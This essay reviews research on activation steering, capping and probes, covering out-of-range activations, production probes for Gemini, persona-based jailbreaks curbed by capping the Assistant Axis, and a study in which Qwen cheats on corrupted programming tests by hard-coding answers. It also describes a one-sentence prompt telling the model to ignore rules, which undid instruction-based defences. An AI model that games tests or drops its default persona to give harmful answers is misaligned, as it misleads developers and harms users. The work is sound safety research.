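*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) tests whether steering can restore honesty or compassion in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B after the models are instructed to be dishonest or dismissive. The paper scores the target trait and the coherence of the text separately, each from 0 to 100. In Llama, a sweep over layers and strengths gave honesty scores of about 62 to 77 at the best layers, with coherence of about 87 to 89. Compassion reached 71 to 78, with coherence between 87 and 95. Adding a fixed compassion vector after layer 30 severely damaged coherence at high strengths.

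Steering could damage the model even when its replies stayed fluent. At settings chosen for good coherence, the fixed vector lowered Llama's scores on all three tests of general ability, and at higher strengths the scores collapsed. The fixed vector also caused the most repetition in longer conversations, and coherence declined over ten turns under compassion steering. A range of steering strengths based on the fluency of single replies would therefore be wider than one based on general ability or long conversations.

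Herbster and colleagues compared fixed addition with a form of clamping that acts only on tokens whose projection is below a boundary between the two kinds of response. It moves them to

$$t = \mu_+ + \alpha\,\sigma_+,$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\sigma_+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections for responses with the desired trait. This preserved ability in most settings but not for honesty on Llama. There, activations from neutral prompts, such as ordinary test questions, often fell near or below the boundary, so the method altered them too. A projection that is normal for an honest confession may not suit a token in a question about chemistry. Staying within a direction's usual interval therefore doesn't guarantee a harmless intervention.

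A classification of failures comes from an art project. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, had Llama-3.2-3B continue Joseph Conrad's novella about a storm at sea from its own output, for hundreds or thousands of passages. They steered the text between calm and storm, and a second language model sorted the failures into three overlapping classes:

- narrative drift, such as a move from the ship to a planet with two moons
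- incoherence, such as the word "sailors" repeated many times
- assistant behaviour, such as a refusal followed by the number of a crisis line

In runs of 529 passages, the judge marked 50% as degenerate without steering and 44% when the researchers controlled the storm through the prompt. The rate was 65% with ordinary steering and 58% with a method that generated several steered candidates and chose the one whose activations best matched the intended storm level. Only the increase above 50% is attributable to steering. Narrative drift was common under every method. Incoherence rose most under ordinary steering, and assistant behaviour occurred almost only in steered text.

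Degenerate text also made further degenerate text more likely. In a test without any intervention, 82% of continuations were clean after ten clean passages, but only 28% were clean after ten degenerate ones. A bad passage late in a run may therefore result from the preceding text rather than the current strength. Sweeps that measure a direction's range should restart from the same clean context at every strength.

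### From steered text to the meaning of a direction

Researchers often treat steering as evidence for what a direction represents. For example, if strongly increasing the activation along a direction makes a model write about joy, they infer that the direction represents joy. This inference assumes that the strong intervention works through the same mechanism that uses the direction at its normal scale, and that the text shows what that mechanism does.

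At extreme strengths, the first premise is doubtful because the steering vector largely bypasses the later layers and determines the output directly. For example, a direction might be active when a user sounds sad, and later layers might use it to choose a comforting reply. If the direction also overlaps slightly with the output directions for "sad" and "crying", moderate steering might make the model kinder, while extreme steering might make it repeat words for sadness. Both results fit the label "sadness", but the repetition is weak evidence of how the model normally uses the direction.

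Interference can have the same effect without any bypass. In the earlier two-feature example, a strong enough feature A made the network predict class B because A set off B's detector. Steering vectors also often contain more than the intended concept. In the main tests by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Gemma wrote one set of texts as first-person examples, and the steered model generated the other without a prompt. The difference between the two sets includes the concept, but probably also the first person and the writer's style. One of these extra components might be too weak at a strength of 1 to cross a threshold in a later layer, but strong enough at 20.

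There is better evidence for the premise at moderate scales. Herbster and colleagues obtained their honesty vector from scenarios in which a model had to admit a failure, then applied it to other tasks. Their form of clamping raised Llama's score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 53.6% to 81.2%. In a game in which two impostors must deceive the rest of the crew, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95%. The vector evidently did more than make the model repeat the wording of a confession. Some of the gain in the game could have come from the impostors playing worse, since the same method reduced Llama's general ability. However, a gentler variant that preserved more of this ability also raised the win rate, to 80%. These results support the label "honesty" near the scale of honest responses, but they don't show that it still applies at ten times that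 scale.

The second premise can fail even when the mechanism is intact. Suppose steering makes a relevant token a hundred times more likely, raising its probability from 0.01% to 1%. A few dozen short completions may still never include it. Text can also contain the concept for the wrong reason, as when the judge mistook "cold" for evil. Wei and colleagues added a coherence check because the linear model they used to score storminess could rate broken text as extremely stormy.

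Loss of fluency and loss of the concept also imply different things. The output that repeats "sailors" is incoherent but still nautical, so the direction may have kept its meaning while the rest of the activation, which the model needs for grammar, became too small for it to use. The refusal with a crisis line is fluent but no longer describes a ship in a storm. This is stronger evidence that the intervention now does something else, because the model can still turn its activations into sentences. Output that contains only hyphens doesn't show whether the concept has survived.

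Combined scores hide this distinction. For AxBench, Xu and colleagues report the harmonic mean of three scores, each from 0 to 2, for the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. A text that scores 1 on fluency and 2 on the other two gets 1.5, as does a text that scores 1 on the concept and 2 on the other two. An upper limit on scale based on the combined score could therefore reflect a loss of either fluency or the concept.

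Steering with random vectors of the same length would be a useful control. If they make the text incoherent at the same strength, the limit on fluency comes from the layer rather than the feature. The concept's own limit would be the strength at which the text is still fluent but no longer expresses the concept. For some directions the text will become incoherent first, so steering will give only a lower bound on the range in which they keep their meaning.

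### Dose-response curves from inside the normal range

Many sweeps provide little evidence about ordinary scales. In the experiments of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, a strength of 1 adds the difference between the average activations of the two sets of texts. Activations on single tokens vary more than averages do, but the ordinary range is probably still only a small part of a sweep that runs to 200. A strong effect at high strengths doesn't show that the direction has any effect within the ordinary range.

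A dose-response curve would start within the feature's normal range. One could record the feature's projections on ordinary text in which it is active, clamp it at their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and their maximum, then continue to two, five and ten times the maximum. At each level, one would measure concept expression, fluency and general ability separately. Inside the normal range, token probabilities would be more informative than sampled text, because activation plateaus can keep small changes from reaching the output. One could also compare the clamped runs with natural texts that have the same projection.

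If the effect begins inside the normal range and grows smoothly past the maximum, the same mechanism is more likely to be producing it throughout. If the effect appears only at three times the maximum, steering doesn't support the label at ordinary scales, even if the text is striking. If the text stays fluent but changes subject at some point along the curve, that point may be the upper limit.

The curve should also include reductions. Lowering the projection on texts where it is naturally high keeps its value within the usual range and tests whether the model relies on the direction. If steering along a direction at ten times its normal maximum makes the model write about joy, but removing the direction while the model processes joyful text changes nothing, the direction may have no role in how the model normally handles joy.

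The clamping formula of Herbster and colleagues is close to what such a curve needs, because it sets the target in standard deviations of observed projections. But they computed those deviations from averages over whole responses, which vary less than projections at single tokens. A target three of these deviations above the mean may be rare among response averages but common among single tokens, so a token-level curve should use token-level statistics.

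The mechanism behind a steering effect can change with strength even when the curve is smooth. To check for such a change, researchers could run each strength twice, once normally and once with every later layer's output held at its unsteered value. In the second run, the vector can affect the text only by reaching the output directly. If the two runs differ at normal strengths but give the same text at ten times the maximum, the later layers no longer contribute to the effect at that strength. The extreme result is then not evidence of what those layers normally do with the direction.

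## Unusual inputs, unusual scales and unpredictable behaviour

Black and colleagues' hope that validity ranges would warn of unpredictable behaviour rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Researchers check what a direction means at certain activation scales.
2. Some inputs to a deployed model push activations outside those scales.
3. Later layers then respond to the direction differently.
4. An interpretation based on the original checks therefore mispredicts what the model does.

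Researchers usually check directions over a limited range, since they name most features from the top examples in one dataset. The scaling and steering experiments showed that later layers can respond differently at extreme scales, but in most of those experiments researchers set the activations by hand. It is less clear whether real inputs produce such extreme activations, and whether the unusual scale causes the bad behaviour or only accompanies it.

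### Unfamiliar images with unusually large activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found in *ReAct* that ordinary photographs of things a network never learned to classify can produce abnormally large activations. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they examined the last hidden layer, which feeds the linear layer that computes the class scores. On ImageNet photographs, all the units had roughly the same average activation. On photographs of species outside ImageNet's categories, the averages varied much more, and some were far above the usual level. Images of unfamiliar scenes and textures produced the same pattern.

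Their method limits every activation in this layer to a ceiling $c$:

$$\bar h_i = \min(h_i, c).$$

They then gave each image a score that rises with its class scores, and treated images with low scores as unfamiliar. The table shows how often this detector wrongly accepted unfamiliar images when its threshold let through 95% of ImageNet photographs. The percentiles come from activations on familiar images.

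| Ceiling | Value of $c$ | Unfamiliar images accepted | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99th percentile | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95th percentile | 1.50 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90th percentile | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80th percentile | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65th percentile | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |

Capping activations at the 99th percentile cut the false acceptance rate by about 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy, so rare, very large values were part of the problem. The best cap for detection was lower, but it changed a tenth of ordinary activations and reduced accuracy by 1.3 points, so it doesn't mark the point where the network stops working normally.

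In a simple model, a ceiling affects unfamiliar images more because their activations are more spread out. If an activation follows a bell curve centred on 0.5, a ceiling of 1 lowers its average by 0.04 when the standard deviation is 0.5 and by 0.20 when it is 1. Sun and colleagues show that a skew towards high values increases the reduction further.

These results are good evidence that real inputs can push activations out of their usual range, but they don't show that the next layer processes those activations differently. That layer is linear, so each unit adds its activation times a fixed weight for each class to that class's score. Raising the activation by 1 changes the scores by the same amount whether it starts at 0.5 or 5. The network was overconfident because it applied its usual weights to activations of abnormal size.

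Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation partly causes the irregular activations, because its stored statistics come from the training images. When they recomputed these statistics on a batch of unfamiliar images, the activations looked normal. But mismatched statistics can't be the whole explanation, because networks with two other kinds of normalisation also had irregular activations. The ceiling also reduced false acceptances in these networks, from 66.3% to 51.6% in one and from 50.3% to 26.8% in the other.

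### Unfamiliar inputs with shrinking activations

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found almost the opposite. As inputs became less like the training data, activations in later layers tended to shrink, and the outputs moved towards a constant. This constant was close to the best output a network could give if it had to ignore its input:

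$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $y_i$ are the training labels. For a classifier, $f^*$ gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% each.

They tested eight datasets with three loss functions. The unfamiliar inputs included noisy and blurred photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects, and product reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier it was to distinguish the two, the closer the main network's outputs generally were to the constant.

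To find out why, they measured the length of $W\phi(x)$ at successive layers, where $\phi(x)$ is the activation and $W$ is the next layer's weight matrix. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, this length fell in the later layers as the researchers rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. The activations also aligned less with the directions the weights respond to most. With less signal from the input, the biases determined more of the output. When the researchers replaced a late layer's signal with zero, the remaining biases alone gave an output close to $f^*$.

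Geng and colleagues reached this lower limit of scale by dimming images, but here the network itself shrank the signal. The measurements therefore support the claim that unfamiliar inputs can change activation scale enough to affect the output. They also show that an upper limit alone would miss many such cases.

The same trends appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and in small image networks with LayerNorm. LayerNorm fixes the length of the vector that enters a layer, but not how strongly the layer responds to it. If a layer responds to only one direction, a vector of length 10 along that direction gives a signal of 10, but the same vector turned by 60° gives a signal of 5. In a transformer, an unfamiliar input could therefore produce a weak signal without a short activation vector, and a monitor that checked only vector length would not detect it.

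Some inputs were exceptions. Images of digits that the researchers had altered to fool the network produced larger activations in every layer and outputs further from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted towards the constant when the photographs were blurry, but not when they contained scattered noisy pixels. As this noise increased, the network's activations grew and its age estimates rose. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

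The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measured different things. A vector can get shorter even when one of its units rises. If four units usually have activations of (1, 1, 1, 1), the vector has length 2. An input that gives (1.7, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) raises one unit by 70%, but the vector's length falls to about 1.7. The studies also used different inputs. Most of Kang and colleagues' unfamiliar images showed known classes in a new form, while those in the ReAct experiments showed unknown classes. Even in the ReAct experiments, with no ceiling on activations, a random ImageNet photograph scored higher than a random unfamiliar image 86% of the time. The networks usually classified unfamiliar images with less confidence, but a minority of those images scored too high.

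Kang and colleagues' evidence is weaker for language models. Their one text experiment used DistilBERT, a small model that classified Amazon reviews. To make the new reviews more different from the training data, they kept only those the model misclassified. Models tend to be less confident about inputs they misclassify, so this selection could account for some of the movement towards the constant. For a model that writes text, the corresponding constant would be the overall frequency of each token. An experiment on such a model would need to select unfamiliar prompts without looking at the model's answers, then test whether its next-token probabilities move towards those frequencies.

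### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

If a network returns the class frequencies from its training data whenever an input is strange enough, its behaviour on such inputs is easy to predict from the training labels alone. But a prediction based on a feature interpretation can still be wrong. Someone who knows that a "fur" direction raises the score for dogs would expect a blurred photograph of a dog to get a high dog score, while the network might give every animal about the same probability.

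Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier becomes almost certain of one class at very large scales. Anyone with the weights can calculate which class that is, even if it is the wrong one. "Unpredictable" can therefore mean that nobody can predict the output, that a particular interpretation leads to the wrong prediction, or only that the output is bad. The argument from scale supports the second of these claims, but it doesn't show that the model's behaviour is erratic or harmful.

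How much harm results also depends on what the network does by default. Kang and colleagues showed this with a task in which a network could classify a CIFAR-10 photograph or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. Naming one of the ten classes without looking at the photograph earns

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

points on average, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the photographs became noisier. A standard classifier had learned only which class was most likely, and it kept answering. Both kinds of network lost the signal from the input, but only one had a safe default.

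Developers can't yet rely on a network to revert to its default on unfamiliar inputs, because Kang and colleagues don't know which inputs cause the reversion or how strong it will be. The digits altered to cause errors are a particular concern because they pushed the network away from its default.

### Probes in production

This problem already affects interpretability tools outside the laboratory. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, for example to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) worked with a team at Google that added probes to deployed versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they found that probes can fail when moved from short contexts to long ones.

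Longer text can make a probe fail even if every token's projection stays in its usual range, so this failure isn't by itself evidence of a problem with activation scale. If a probe averages its readings over all tokens, and a harmful passage of 50 tokens raises the reading on each of its tokens by 4, the average rises by 2 in a text of 100 tokens but by only 0.02 in one of 10,000. A probe that uses the highest reading instead gives more false alarms as the text gets longer. If each harmless token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the false alarm rate is about 1% for a text of 100 tokens and 99% for one of 50,000.

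A linear probe has no internal threshold that could change how it measures a direction at large scales. If long contexts shifted every projection upwards, harmful tokens might still score higher than harmless ones, but the fixed cut-off between them would be too low. To show that scale caused a failure, one would compare projections on matching tokens in short and long contexts, correct any shift, and check whether the probe's accuracy recovers.

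### Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

Activation capping is a more direct test because it changes an activation's projection onto a direction only when that projection leaves a chosen range. If an unusual projection causes bad behaviour, returning it to that range should reduce the behaviour with little effect elsewhere.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried this with the direction that separates a chatbot's default persona from other characters. They had three open-weight models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate. They also collected answers from the models' default persona, the helpful Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default persona minus the average across the characters.

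The models stayed close to the Assistant end of this axis in simulated conversations about coding or writing, but often moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the model's own consciousness, although the user did not try to cause this. So ordinary topics can move a language model's projection out of the range typical of its default behaviour. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection, but predicted the change since the previous reply poorly.

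For capping, the researchers scaled the axis to a unit vector $v$ and updated the activation $h$ at each chosen layer by

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0),$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection and $\tau$ is the threshold. With $\tau = 5$, a projection of 3 becomes 5 and a projection of 8 stays the same. Despite its name, the cap is a floor here, since it stops the model from moving too far from the Assistant.

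To set $\tau$, they computed the projections of 912,000 responses, including default and role-playing ones. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that the average default response lies at about the same point, so the threshold is a typical value for the Assistant, not the limit of its normal range. If default responses are spread evenly around their average, applying this threshold would change roughly half of them.

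Capping had useful effects only when applied to several layers at once. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the second half of the network. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few improved slightly.

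Many attacks still worked despite the large reduction. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold using results from the same kinds of tests, which may make the reported trade-off look somewhat better than it would on new tests. In replayed conversations with simulated users, capped models stopped encouraging delusions and social isolation, but these were selected examples.

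### Capping and reward hacking

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used capping against reward hacking, in which a model achieves a high score without doing what its developers intended. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks whose tests they had corrupted so that no honest solution could pass. The model could either fail honestly or cheat, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers.

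They built a direction from sentences in the model's reasoning, with those that moved towards cheating on one side and those that rejected it on the other. At layer 35, they limited the projection $p$ on this direction to a maximum of $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\, p - \tau)\,v.$$

For comparison, they lowered the projection by a fixed amount at every reasoning token, and separately tried written instructions against cheating. They ran 30 tasks twice under each condition, and tested the model on the uncorrupted versions to see whether it could still program.

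| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved uncorrupted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Lower every projection by 2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Lower every projection by 6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Written instructions | 2% | 78% | 77% |

With 60 runs per condition, small differences between interventions could easily be due to chance. A cheating rate of 3% has a 90% confidence interval of 1% to 10%, and a rate of 10% has an interval of 5% to 18%. The fall from 27% is much harder to attribute to chance. Written instructions worked about as well as capping, but adding one sentence that told the model to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests removed most of their benefit. Meek and colleagues did not report the same attack against capping, so it is plausible but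 untested that capping would resist it better.

The direction may also represent more than cheating. Sentences that rejected cheating often came just before the model gave up and submitted its work, and the direction overlaps slightly with a direction that represents being close to the next action. Pushing the model away from cheating may therefore also make it finish sooner, which could prevent some cheating by leaving it less time to think of a way to cheat.

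### Did the directions lose their meaning?

Capping could work for either of two reasons. Later layers may process the direction incorrectly when the projection is outside its usual range, and capping restores correct processing. Or they may process it correctly, and an unusual projection means that the model is changing persona or preparing to cheat. Capping would then weaken a signal that still has its original meaning. Both explanations predict less bad behaviour, so observing a reduction isn't enough to show which is right.

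Most of the other evidence suggests that the direction keeps its meaning. Lu and colleagues had models play a character in one turn, then asked a harmful question in the next. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more likely the second was to be harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude. In another conversation, Qwen began as a broker of illegal financial information, then moved back towards the Assistant end as the user asked for ordinary explanations. It had complied with earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the runs. The direction would be unlikely to track behaviour in this way if it had lost its meaning.

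The low projections were also unusual only for the Assistant. In many of the 912,000 reference responses, the model was playing another character, so the network often produces activations far from the Assistant end. A chatbot that drifts into a mystical persona may be well outside its default range but still within the range where the axis distinguishes characters. The axis leaves out some important differences between them. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

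Very strong steering is a better candidate for a change of meaning. When Lu and colleagues pushed models moderately away from the Assistant, the models often claimed to be a person or a machine with a different name. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma shifted to poetic, mystical prose. The far end of the axis could represent this style, since bards, ghosts and prophets lie in that direction. The shift could also be a side effect of extreme steering, like the repeated words in earlier experiments.

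For reward hacking, the highest projection in the tokens before an edit predicted cheating better than the average did. This does not support the idea that meaning breaks down at extremes, because the direction was built to detect cheating and was most informative where it was largest, just before the model cheated. A method for decoding directions into words also linked its positive end to "trick" and "disguised", which fits the original label.

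A fixed shift that lowered every projection by 2 reduced cheating to 3%, even though it left the differences between tokens at layer 35 unchanged and was small compared with the 16 units between the highest and lowest caps. If the problem were a misreading confined to extreme projections, the shift would probably reduce cheating less than a cap that removed the extremes. The shift may have brought a few critical peaks below a threshold in a later layer, but a threshold that responds to strong evidence of cheating is also consistent with the direction's usual meaning.

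Meek and colleagues applied the same direction to 309 written tasks that invited other kinds of reward hacking, after choosing new strengths on 91 similar tasks. Lowering every projection by 24 reduced cheating from 42% to 28%, whereas lowering it by 6 had eliminated cheating in the programming tasks. The direction's meaning partly carried over, but its useful range did not. A cap taken from one kind of text may be too strict or too loose for another.

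Measuring local effects could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would collect natural activations from inside and outside the usual range, move each by the same small amount along the direction, and measure how the probabilities of relevant responses change. If the effects match, the direction has kept its meaning. If the effects weaken, reverse or spread to unrelated responses only outside the range, later layers probably process the direction differently there. As with steering, random directions would be a useful control.

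### Failures at ordinary scales

A model can also fail when every projection is normal. Suppose an image classifier has learned to recognise cows partly by the grass around them. It may miss a cow on a beach because the projection onto the grass direction is near zero. That value is ordinary, since most photographs contain no grass, and later layers use it as they did in training. The mistake comes from relying on a misleading cue. The direction still represents grass, so the value would correctly fall within the validity range for "grass".

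The age estimates on noisy photographs show how such a cue can also produce unusually large activations. If Kang and colleagues' explanation is right, the network measured rough texture correctly but treated it as evidence of age, which led to the larger activations. Capping them might improve the estimates, but the network would still treat rough texture as evidence of age. A photograph with slightly rough texture could therefore cause a smaller error while activations stayed well inside the usual range.

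Bad behaviour also persisted within the limits researchers set. When Meek and colleagues kept every layer-35 projection at or below 0 during reasoning, the model still cheated in 10% of runs. Some persona attacks succeeded under capping, even though the model's projections at the capped layers were all typical of the Assistant or higher. Some of these failures may have involved other directions or layers, which a limit on one direction doesn't cover. New combinations of ordinary features can cause errors too, as in the pentagon example.

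Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise many false alarms if such inputs are rare. With the best ceiling from the ReAct experiments, the detector caught about 69% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flagged 5% of familiar ones. If 1% of the images in deployment were unfamiliar, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. The model also handles some unfamiliar images well.

To find out how much unusual scale contributes to failures, researchers would need to compare failure rates inside and outside the range on the same stream of inputs. Suppose a model fails on 1,000 of a million inputs, and 10,000 inputs produce an out-of-range projection. If 100 of the failures are among those 10,000, the failure rate is 1% outside the range and about 0.09% inside. Failure is then about eleven times as likely outside the range, but 90% of failures still occur inside it. Researchers could then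 bring the projections in the 100 out-of-range failures back into range and count how many of those failures disappear.
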